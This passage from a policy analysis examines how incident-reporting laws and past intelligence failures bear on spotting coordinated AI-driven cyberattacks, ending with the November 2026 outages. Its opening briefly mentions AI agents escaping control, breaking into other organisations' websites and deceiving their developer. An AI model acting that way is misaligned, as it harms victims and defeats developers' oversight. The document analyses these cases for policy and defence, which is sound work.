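| The agents act outside anyone's control, and nobody is hurt | No report, unless a model deceived its developer in the way described above | Probably no report, for the same reason |
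| A person directs the agents, and the old aircraft part causes one death | No report | Within 10 days |
| The agents act outside anyone's control, and the part causes one death | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Within 10 days |

The invented attack belongs in one of the first two rows, so a developer that discovered it would probably not have to report it under any of these laws. The Medicare breach was probably not reportable either, because nobody was hurt and the agent broke into someone else's website without any sign that it had deceived OpenAI. The escape that led to the Hugging Face breach comes closer to SB 53's last category, though exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception. If the Medicare breach had been reportable and OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, SB 53 would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before the email to Services Australia.

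Without such high thresholds, a state office might receive a report about every suspicious customer. It would soon have more reports than it could read, and many of those customers would be innocent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a system for reporting harm from AI, with thresholds set according to its purpose. SB 53's thresholds suit a law about catastrophes but are poorly suited to linking small incidents. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely used system for collecting reports of near misses, which aviation has had for decades. They also consider it an open question whether harm spread across many uses of one model counts as one incident or many.

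A narrower duty might work better for linking incidents. Developers would report only accounts that appeared to be attacking organisations in several sectors. Anthropic banned 832 accounts in a year, and only some of those would qualify, so the number of reports from one company would probably be manageable. In the invented case, a developer that spotted the account on day four could send CISA a list naming a water utility, an airline, five banks and a hospital pharmacy, and CISA would have six days left to call them.

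## What reviews of intelligence failures found

A list of victims, like the one an AI developer might send to CISA, helps only if its recipients understand it and act in time. Reviews of past intelligence failures show how this can go wrong, because the investigators could read secret files and question the officials who had handled them. Before the September 2001 attacks and the attempted airliner bombing in December 2009, officials had important facts but did not connect them. When assessing Iraq's weapons and a series of computer intrusions in 1998, officials saw connections that did not exist.

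### Leads that nobody joined in 2001

The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* traces several leads that American agencies had in the summer before al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington.

| Fact | Who had it | Who could have used it | What stopped them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people of interest to investigators were attending flight schools in Arizona | An FBI agent in Phoenix | FBI staff handling the Moussaoui case | Managers at headquarters never saw his memo |
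| Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying, was training on a Boeing 747 simulator | The FBI in Minneapolis and, from 23 August, the director of the CIA | White House officials already worried about al-Qaeda | The director saw it as the FBI's case |
| Khalid al-Mihdhar had a US visa, and his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles | The CIA | FBI agents investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the warship USS Cole | The CIA did not tell them |
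| A plotter known as "Mukhtar" was Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who was recruiting people to travel to the United States | The CIA | The CIA's own analysts | No unit had the job of following up |

In July, the Phoenix agent wrote his memo suggesting that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He recommended contacting the schools and discussing the idea with other agencies. Immigration officers arrested Moussaoui in mid-August for overstaying his visa. The Minneapolis agent suspected a hijacking plot and wanted to search Moussaoui's laptop, but FBI headquarters thought the evidence was too weak to apply for a warrant. By late August, the memo, the Moussaoui case and the search for Mihdhar had all reached the same section at headquarters.

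The CIA and the FBI nearly combined what they knew about Mihdhar on 11 June, when a CIA analyst met the Cole investigators in New York. An FBI colleague showed them photographs of Mihdhar and others at a meeting in Kuala Lumpur. The CIA analyst knew about the visa and about Hazmi's flight, but he did not volunteer this information and nobody asked him for it. Two days later, Mihdhar received a new visa.

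An FBI analyst working at the CIA began rereading old cables in her spare time on 24 July, and by 21 August she had realised that the two men might be in the country. On 28 August, headquarters asked the New York office to find Mihdhar but marked the request "Routine", which allowed 30 days. The office gave it to an agent who had never handled a terrorism lead. An experienced Cole investigator offered to help, but an analyst at headquarters told him that the rules separating criminal and intelligence investigations forbade it. The headquarters analyst had apparently misunderstood the rules, and he could have searched under his existing case. Lawyers who are unsure whether a hospital may share an incident report could hinder an investigation in the same way.

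A phone linked Moussaoui to Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the attacks. Another plotter, Ramzi Binalshibh, had used it to communicate with both men. Investigators discovered this only after the attacks, and the Commission thought it would have been hard to find earlier without a lot of help from Germany.

Senior officials had received many general warnings, including more than 40 articles about bin Laden in the president's daily briefings between 20 January and 10 September. But most of the threats pointed overseas, so foreign intelligence agencies watched for attacks abroad. Domestic agencies waited for evidence of plotters already living in the United States, and nobody was looking for foreigners who would enter the country to attack it.

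The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight — and Hindsight* says that the CIA's counterterrorism centre had not listed the signs that would precede an attack with aircraft, such as suspected terrorists learning to fly large jets. With such a list, analysts might have been looking for information like the Phoenix memo when it arrived. CISA could make a similar list for attacks across sectors. The first sign on it could be one contractor's login changing records at two unrelated companies.

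The Commission is cautious about what better linking would have achieved. It does not believe the Phoenix memo would have uncovered the plot, though the memo might have made headquarters take Moussaoui more seriously. It thinks detaining Mihdhar and Hazmi, or publicising Moussaoui's arrest, could have derailed the attacks.

### The failures of 2009, after the reforms

Congress responded by creating the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) to bring together all the government's intelligence on terrorism. On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, still boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb, which failed to explode properly. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists 14 points of failure, which fall roughly into five kinds.

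| Kind of failure | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies did not collect information | 1 | The National Security Agency did not pursue opportunities to learn more |
| Information did not reach the people who needed it | 4 | An error in an FBI analyst's computer profile hid relevant reports from her |
| Staff did not search for reports or connect them | 6 | A CIA office's search for his name was too limited to find the key reports |
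| Analysts were concentrating on something else | 1 | They were watching for attacks in Yemen |
| Officials did not act | 2 | The State Department did not revoke his visa |

After a meeting with Abdulmutallab's father, American embassy officials in Nigeria recommended banning Abdulmutallab from flights. Staff at CIA headquarters and the NCTC decided that the evidence justified only an entry in a general database. The NCTC's watchlisting office then followed its normal practice of processing the information it had received without looking for more.

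Officials disagreed about whether the reforms had fixed information sharing. The director of national intelligence said that agencies had shared what they knew in 2009 but failed to understand it. The former chairmen of the 9/11 Commission also blamed analysis, according to ASIS International's *9-11 Commission Co-Chairs* (2010). Two senators on the committee, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, replied that some of the same failures had occurred in 2001. The list of 14 failures gives both sides some support, since more of them concern analysis but four concern information that did not reach the right people.

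The senators also pointed out that the CIA and the NCTC each had access to all the relevant reports, so either could have connected them. But the NCTC did not consider itself solely responsible for doing so. Its daily report followed only the most serious threats, and no single office examined the rest. The economist Thomas Schelling had observed in his foreword to a 1962 book on Pearl Harbor that surprise includes dangers "that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of" (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

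The 2009 case suggests that CIRCIA will not solve the problem just by sending incident reports to CISA. Having all the reports in one place makes comparison possible, but someone must still be assigned to compare them, including those that look unimportant, and be given the time and search tools to do it.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Schelling wrote his foreword for Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*. According to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), she attributed the surprise of Japan's attack in December 1941 to a failure to see the signals amid the noise. A signal is a clue to what the enemy will do, and noise is the mass of irrelevant or misleading clues around it.

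In the autumn of 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, including one asking the consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay within Pearl Harbor. The request looked like an obvious warning after the attack, but Tokyo had also been asking about ships in other ports. Many other clues pointed to Southeast Asia, which Japan also attacked.

On the morning of 7 December, an American destroyer attacked a submarine outside the harbour. Within half an hour, army radar operators detected a large group of aircraft approaching the island. Naval officers had received false submarine reports before and wanted confirmation. The army officer who took the radar report assumed the aircraft were American bombers due from California. Both responses were sensible, like those of the airline supervisor and the pharmacist in the invented case. But the two reports together were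 much harder to explain innocently, and the navy and the army did not compare them before the bombs fell.

### Can anyone prevent such failures?

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that reforms can make intelligence failures less common but cannot eliminate them. The evidence is usually ambiguous, and many remedies for one error make another more likely. If analysts pass on every worrying sign, leaders stop listening. If they always assume the worst, they waste money on precautions and may provoke the enemy. If one office combines all the agencies' views, leaders may no longer hear a dissenting view that turns out to be right.

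Betts also thinks the fault often lies with leaders who don't use a warning. In a passage quoted by The American Interest (2007), he writes that even excellent intelligence is worthless when people with the power to act ignore it.

Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, argued in his 2013 book *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* that most studies had looked only at failures. He compared failures with attacks that intelligence had helped to stop, and concluded that prevention takes a specific warning and a decision-maker willing to believe it. General warnings that an enemy is planning something are common but seldom lead to effective action.

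Dahl's examples include the Battle of Midway, six months after Pearl Harbor. American codebreakers knew that Japan planned to attack a place it called "AF" and suspected that this was Midway, an American island base. At their suggestion, the base announced by radio that its water plant had broken down. The codebreakers soon intercepted a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted them and had his aircraft carriers waiting.

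The trick worked because only one explanation fit the trace it produced. A security team could do something similar by leaving a decoy login at the water utility and nowhere else. If somebody then tried it at the airline, the login must have come from the utility, though that person might have bought it from the thief.

Betts and Dahl agree on more than their titles suggest, since an agency can stop many attacks and still miss some. Dahl's two conditions fit the events of 2001 well. Senior officials were worried, but their warnings were mostly general. The director of the CIA heard about Moussaoui's flight training but saw no connection to al-Qaeda, and senior managers apparently never heard about the search for Mihdhar. Dahl's theory is less useful for deciding in advance which warning to trust, because a warning's accuracy and a leader's good judgement are much easier to recognise after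 an attack has failed. Somebody would also have to link the first incidents before anyone could give a specific warning about an attack across sectors.

### The effect of hindsight

People who know how a story ended tend to think they would have predicted it. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. People who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than people who were told none did, even when he asked them to ignore it. In another study, he and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When recalling their estimates afterwards, people tended to overstate the chances they had given to events they thought had happened.

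Reviews are open to the same bias because they start with the attack and work backwards to the leads that mattered. The Senate Intelligence Committee acknowledges that the reports on Abdulmutallab were among thousands, and that officials considered other threats more pressing. In August 2001 the FBI was running about 70 full investigations that it considered related to bin Laden. Its head of counterterrorism later said he wished he had had 500 analysts on the subject instead of two. No review counted how many other memos looked as worrying as the Phoenix memo and led nowhere, so nobody can calculate how many false alarms the FBI would have had to investigate to catch the real one.

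A separate panel on the 2009 attempt, led by former acting CIA director John McLaughlin, concluded more modestly that missed opportunities "could have increased the odds" of detection, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Lessons from the 2009 Fort Hood Shooting*. A review probably can't establish more than that.

Some mistakes were avoidable even without hindsight. The FBI's message to other agencies about Moussaoui included an FAA comment that Middle Easterners often attended American flight schools. This was a base rate for the wrong group, and it would have been more useful to ask the flight school how many students with almost no flying experience paid to practise taking off and landing a 747. The school could have answered that.

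### Iraq's weapons: seeing a programme that did not exist

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and had biological and probably chemical weapons. Investigators found no such programme or stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) calls the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgements about these weapons.

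The agencies had made the opposite mistake before the 1991 Gulf War and underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. Analysts were determined not to repeat it, and the attacks of September 2001 made them even more afraid of underestimating an enemy. The WMD Commission considers their suspicion of Iraq reasonable. But according to its *Case Study*, the hypothesis that Iraq had the weapons "hardened into a presumption" over time, and analysts began to demand proof that it did not.

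The strongest example concerns aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets, and analysts dismissed this as a cover story.

Iraq would have said the tubes were for rockets whether it was telling the truth or hiding a nuclear programme. The statement therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and was no evidence for either explanation, but analysts treated it as support for their theory. They largely set aside the tubes' dimensions, which were exactly the same as those of tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. If a rocket programme would certainly order that size and a centrifuge programme would do so one time in 20, the match multiplies the odds of rockets over centrifuges by 20.

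US intelligence agencies also counted some evidence about Iraqi weapons more than once. Nearly all the information about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The president's daily briefings repeated claims from the same sources, which made the claims seem newly confirmed. Analysts kept using another source's reports after officials had identified him as a fabricator, because the agencies had no reliable system for recalling them. Cyber analysts have the same problem when several companies pass on one mistaken indicator. STIX, a standard format for sharing threat data, lets the sender mark an item as revoked, but this helps only if recipients remove it from their own records and reconsider the links they based on it.

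The Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, although it thought their working environment discouraged scepticism. It had no authority to examine how political leaders used the intelligence.

An analyst who suspects a coordinated attack could make the same mistake. She might count a network address shared by two victims as evidence of one actor, but take the absence of a shared address to mean that the actor is good at hiding. Looking for shared addresses then can't test her theory, because she would keep it whatever she found.

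### Solar Sunrise: teenagers taken for Iraq

In February 1998, intruders broke into at least 11 American military computer systems, in a case the FBI called Solar Sunrise. The United States was sending forces to the Persian Gulf at the time because Iraq was obstructing weapons inspectors. Investigators traced some of the traffic to an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, one of the few gateways into Iraq (National Security Archive, 2023). Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre told President Clinton that the intrusions might be the first shots of a real cyber war, perhaps by Iraq (*Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, The Irish Times).

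The intruders were two 16-year-olds in California and a teenager in Israel who guided them. *Items Proposed for Dissemination to the NSC* (Freeh, 1998) describes how the FBI found them. The Air Force reported the intrusions to the FBI on 3 February. Investigators obtained a court order to intercept the intruders' data, and on 25 February they searched the two Californians' homes, where both confessed.

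Investigators correctly linked the intrusions to one another, since the same small group was behind them, but they also mistakenly suspected a connection with the crisis in Iraq, on weak evidence. The route of the traffic was weak evidence because attackers can go through any country, and these had also gone through universities such as Harvard. The method was weak evidence too, because it exploited a known flaw that other intruders had been using for about a year. People found the timing most convincing, but the United States has so many military commitments that a break-in will often coincide with a crisis.

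Michael Vatis, who ran the FBI centre that coordinated the Solar Sunrise investigation, concluded that investigators should collect evidence from victims before deciding who is responsible or how to respond. His *Statement for the Record* of March 2000 says that the investigation cleared Iraq "within several days", although Freeh's memo dates the searches 22 days after the first report. It also describes a later series of intrusions into government networks that appeared to come from Russia. Investigators who assumed, based on Solar Sunrise, that teenagers were responsible could have made the opposite mistake.

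### Do these findings apply to fast, automated attacks?

The findings about investigators should apply well to AI-driven attacks, because people will still read reports, misunderstand rules and become attached to theories. The findings about how to stop an attack apply less well. The hijackers needed visas, flight training and months of preparation, and arresting one of them might have ended the plot. AI agents don't cross borders, and an operator who loses one can start another. Cancelling a login that the whole attack depends on might work like an arrest, but the operator may have other logins.

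Speed is the biggest difference. The FBI analyst took four weeks to find the cables about Mihdhar and Hazmi, the New York office had 30 days to look for Mihdhar, and the Solar Sunrise investigators needed 22 days to reach the teenagers' homes. Each period was longer than the ten-day attack in the invented case. Software could now search the cables in seconds, and the Senate committee recommended better search tools. But faster searches would also produce false links faster, and a person would still have to decide what to do about them.

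*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* uses Pearl Harbor to examine the choice between warning now and waiting for better evidence. A simple calculation shows why speed matters. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that one actor is behind a cluster. A correct warning today would prevent $100 million of damage, and a false one would cost $20 million in needless shutdowns. The expected benefit of warning today is:

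0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = $16 million

If she waits until she is certain, she avoids the cost of a false warning, but some damage happens in the meantime. If that damage is d million dollars, the expected benefit of waiting is:

0.3 × (100 − d)

Waiting is better only if d is less than about 47. If the damage builds up evenly over ten days, she can spend up to four days checking. If the agents will finish this afternoon, she should warn at once, even though she will probably be wrong. She can reduce the harm from a false alarm by asking organisations to check their logs or reset a contractor's login, which is much less disruptive than shutting anything down.

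### Where the chain broke

| Step that failed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Not noticed | Doctors did not recognise anthrax in the first seven patients in 2001 |
| Not reported | The CIA did not tell the FBI about Mihdhar's visa; it sent out a key report on Abdulmutallab only after the attempted bombing |
| Not compared | The submarine and the aircraft at Pearl Harbor; the Phoenix memo and Moussaoui's arrest; the reports on Abdulmutallab at the NCTC |
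| Wrongly linked | Solar Sunrise and the Iraq crisis; Iraq's aluminium tubes and a nuclear programme; an Illinois fusion centre's story of Russian hackers and a broken water pump |
| Not acted on | The FBI gave the search for Mihdhar 30 days; officials rejected the embassy's advice to ban Abdulmutallab from flights |

The table probably understates how often people fail to notice an attack. Reviewers work from records, and an incident that everyone dismissed as a clerical error leaves few of them. Governments also order reviews mainly after disasters or near-disasters. If the invented attack ended with eight organisations correcting their own small errors, nobody would order a review.

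## The November 2026 outages and other clusters without an attacker

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, technology failures cut off email for many Microsoft customers, grounded flights across the United States, delayed payments at several large banks and disrupted a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA). Many people suspected an attack, but officials denied it within days. The evidence published since then supports the denials, though it is much stronger for some outages than for others.

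### Seven outages in six days

The dates and stated causes below come mainly from ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) and Hanson's *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (2026).

| Date | What failed | Stated cause | Who gave the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft 365, especially email, for almost 24 hours | A hidden software defect that heavy traffic exposed | Microsoft |
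| 13 November | Radar and communications at 17 air traffic control centres, which led to a nationwide ground stop of more than four hours | A new router that flooded the network with data | The FAA |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase, with delays at other large banks | A "software bug" | JPMorgan |
| 16 November | United Airlines' apps for pilots | A "technology issue" | United |
| 17 November | Apple Pay, the App Store and iCloud, for a few thousand users | An internal update | Apple |
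| 17 November | Sign-in on Marriott's website and app | A technical issue | Marriott |
| 17 November | The NSA's classified internal network | Scheduled maintenance | The NSA |

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, gives the fullest explanation. It attributes the outage to a Windows defect on the servers that pass traffic to the company's email service. Three ordinary conditions coincided. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. The overloaded servers stopped responding, and at the worst point more than 80 per cent were out of action, according to Hanson. The defect existed only in a configuration that the email service used, not in standard Windows, so it could not have directly brought down other organisations' Windows computers.

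The FAA's trouble began a little over four hours after Microsoft's email recovered. The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that technicians had tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October (AP, *Kan. Congresswoman grills FAA boss on nationwide groundstop*, 2026). He said a technician tried again on 13 November and forced the installation through, unaware that the main fibre-optic line had a fault. This set off a flood of messages that spread from a backup copper line through the network. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights after the ground stop, though the FAA does not attribute all of the cancellations to it.

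The contractor, L3Harris, blamed incompatible routers instead, according to ABC News' *FAA leader to face Congress* (2026). The difference may matter a great deal for who pays, but neither explanation involves an attacker. Kite's *FAA ground stop* (2026) reports that the FBI and the network equipment makers Juniper and Cisco helped the FAA check its explanation by assisting with tests on routers in Texas and Arkansas.

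The other five organisations gave only brief public explanations. JPMorgan's bug also delayed payments for other banks' customers, so one bug could look like several incidents, as could the Eurosystem's hardware fault in 2025.

### How officials concluded that nobody had coordinated the outages

On 17 November, the day of the NSA failure, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said on television that the outages were neither a cyberattack nor a coordinated effort by a state. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them "completely unrelated". According to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026), Clayton said that officials always ask first whether such events are an attack. He was "fairly confident" of the answer because they had looked for attacks of this kind before, but he did not describe the checks.

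The officials seem to have relied mostly on explaining each outage separately. This rules out coordination quickly, because if every failure has its own innocent cause, there is no link to find. Investigators also don't have to combine the records of seven organisations. But the method works only if the explanations are right. In the invented case, the airline blames a clerk and the pharmacist blames a miscount, so the same method would clear both incidents and miss the link.

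Clayton repeated his conclusion to the House Homeland Security Committee on 18 November, saying it followed "a great deal of digital diligence" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration* quotes Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin as "98% confident" that hostile hackers were not involved. Both statements are conclusions rather than evidence. Microsoft's final report came out two days after the hearing, and Bedford's detailed testimony came 13 days after it.

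Mullin did not say where his figure came from, but a rough calculation shows why "not coordinated" is a safer claim than "no attacks". Suppose each of the seven outages independently had a 2 per cent chance of being an attack. The chance of at least one attack would be about 13 per cent, but the chance of at least two, which a coordinated attack requires, would be only 0.8 per cent. The chances are not independent, however. If investigators had found an intruder behind the FAA's router, they would have had good reason to look again at the other six outages.

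The officials did not say whether anyone had searched the organisations' records for a shared login, supplier or network address, or how many outages of this size occur in an ordinary week.

### The attack on the Agriculture Department

One federal department did suffer an attack that week. On Monday 16 November, the part of the Agriculture Department that handles payments to farmers told people about a security breach and said it had shut down its mapping, payment and contracting systems, according to a source in ABC News' *USDA hit with cyberattack* (2026). The breach became public on 19 November, the day after the hearing. *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) cites an internal email about the breach and reports that the intruder's identity was unclear.

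Richard Fordyce, the under secretary responsible, distinguished the incident from the others by calling it a "cyberthreat" and not a "software update". His statement establishes what kind of incident it was, but not whether the same intruder had attacked anyone else. The strongest reason to treat the incident as unrelated to the outages is that the two largest outages have well-documented causes of their own.

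JPMorgan also reported that hackers had targeted companies that provide services to the bank and had obtained some customers' personal information. The bank attributed its payment failure to its own software, although the failure and the data theft happened within days of each other and look like parts of one event.

Real attacks were common enough that autumn for one to coincide with a run of faults. Skinner reports that CISA said in early December it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure.

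### Did a rush to patch software cause the outages?

Clayton and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, both suggested that the outages had hurried patching in common. AI now finds software flaws much faster than people used to, so organisations have to install many patches quickly, and some patches break working systems. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*, reports that officials told the committee much the same, attributing the outages to routine maintenance and patching.

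This would be a looser common cause than one faulty update. The organisations would have installed different patches, each with its own fault, but the pressure to patch would have made outages more frequent everywhere. The outages could then be "completely unrelated", as Rubio put it, and still come in clusters.

The theory fits the NSA best, since Clayton named the agency among those that were patching, though the NSA mentioned only routine maintenance. Apple's internal update might fit too, but Apple did not say what it was for.

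A rush to patch explains the two largest outages badly. Microsoft introduced its defect in July, in a fix for the servers that later failed, and the defect lay dormant until November (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). The company's tests missed it, partly because they concentrated on weaker hardware. The FAA's contractor was replacing old copper wiring with fibre, a modernisation job that had already failed once in October. JPMorgan, United and Marriott have said too little to judge whether patching caused their outages. On the public evidence, a rush to patch explains at most one or two of the seven outages.

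Clayton's phrase to Congress, "maintenance and technical changes", covers more of the outages but explains less, because organisations change their systems every week and most weeks have no national ground stop. Testing the patching theory would require knowing how many urgent patches organisations installed that autumn, how many outages followed within a day or two, and how both figures compared with the previous year.

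Publicity probably made the cluster look larger. After the Microsoft and FAA failures, reporters were looking for more outages. Apple's trouble affected a few thousand of its hundreds of millions of users, and United fixed its problem quickly. Neither would have attracted much national attention in a quiet month. *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (Chiacu, Alper and Stone, 2026) notes that disruptions occurred on every weekday from Thursday to Tuesday, but this is less remarkable than it sounds because people picked out the pattern only afterwards.

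### Three failures on 8 July 2015

A similar scare in 2015 lasted about a day. On the morning of 8 July, a router problem led United Airlines to ground its flights for more than an hour. At 11:32 the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading for over three and a half hours. The Wall Street Journal's website failed soon after trading stopped. The evening before, someone using a Twitter account associated with the hacker collective Anonymous had wondered whether the next day would be bad for Wall Street.

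FBI director James Comey told senators that afternoon that he did not love coincidences but saw no sign of an intrusion. By the next day the exchange had explained that it began installing new trading software the evening before the outage, and that some of the gateways connecting customers to it were running a version that did not match.

The exchange could find its fault quickly because it had changed the system only hours earlier and had recorded the change. The exchange's outage may have caused the newspaper's failure, since readers probably rushed to the newspaper's site for news about it. That left two independent failures to explain, one at the airline and one at the exchange, each of which controlled the equipment involved.

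The case was awkward because investigators had no single cause to announce. People had to accept separate explanations, which are less satisfying than one and leave room for doubt. The November 2026 outages presented the same difficulty, but they involved more than twice as many organisations, one of them secret, and happened when AI-driven attacks were in the news.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

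On 19 July 2024, computers crashed at airlines, hospitals, banks, broadcasters and emergency call centres around the world. They all ran security software from CrowdStrike. At 04:09 UTC the company had sent out a small configuration file that made the software look for a 21st item in a list of 20. The software read memory it should not have touched, and Windows shut down. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, fewer than 1 per cent of those running Windows.

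CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Its chief executive announced less than six hours after the release that a defective update was responsible and that there had been no attack. Several things made the cause easy to find:

- The victims all had the same symptom at about the same time, and the error often named a CrowdStrike file.
- Windows computers without the software kept working, as did Macs, and so did computers that had been switched off during the 78 minutes.
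- One company knew exactly what it had sent out and when.

The spread across sectors makes the invented attack hard to recognise, but it helped here. An airline and a hospital have few products in common, so there were few shared products to check. In November 2026 the organisations had different symptoms on different days, and no supplier said it had caused all the outages.

Even so, many people in 2024 mistakenly thought the CrowdStrike failure included a separate fault in Microsoft's cloud service, which had disrupted several American airlines the evening before. A malicious update would have crashed the same computers in the same way, so the symptoms could not rule out sabotage, and only CrowdStrike's own records could show that the file was a mistake.

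### The empty review board

The Cyber Safety Review Board might have examined the November outages together. President Biden created it by executive order in 2021, modeling it on the board that investigates plane crashes. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were reviewing Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks, and has not announced new ones. Hanson found that no federal agency had published a joint account of the outages. Bedford's testimony in December covered only the FAA's part.

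Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, argues for an independent investigator because the companies' and agencies' explanations are self-serving, though they may be accurate. This is a fair objection to the one-line statements, but it has less force against Microsoft's report, which is an embarrassing account of the company's own defect.

The old board might not have taken the case. Its charter covered events that caused serious harm, whether or not hackers were responsible, but all three of its completed reviews concerned security flaws or intruders. It also depended on the president, the homeland security secretary or the head of CISA to assign it an incident, and it could not compel anyone to testify. Representative Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, wanted stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest before anyone revived the board.

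Members of Congress have proposed two replacements. Senator Ed Markey's bill, from September 2026, would create an independent five-member board that could subpoena witnesses but would not assign legal blame. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the board's main subject as hacks by AI agents, including narrowly averted ones. Such a board would probably have had no authority over a failed router installation. It would also share a weakness with the proposed AI sharing centres, since investigators might first have to show that AI agents were involved.

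The ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced on 17 November, would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reports that lawmakers also want safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use. A board that looks for root causes seems better suited to outages like those in November, provided its final charter covers accidents. Placing it inside CISA would give it easier access to incident reports but make it somewhat less independent.

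Neither board would be likely to catch an attack in progress. The old board took about eight months to review a single intrusion at Microsoft. Its successor could be more useful when the next cluster occurs, by having recorded which earlier clusters were coincidences, which had a common cause and which were attacks. Both bills are in committee, and if they do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
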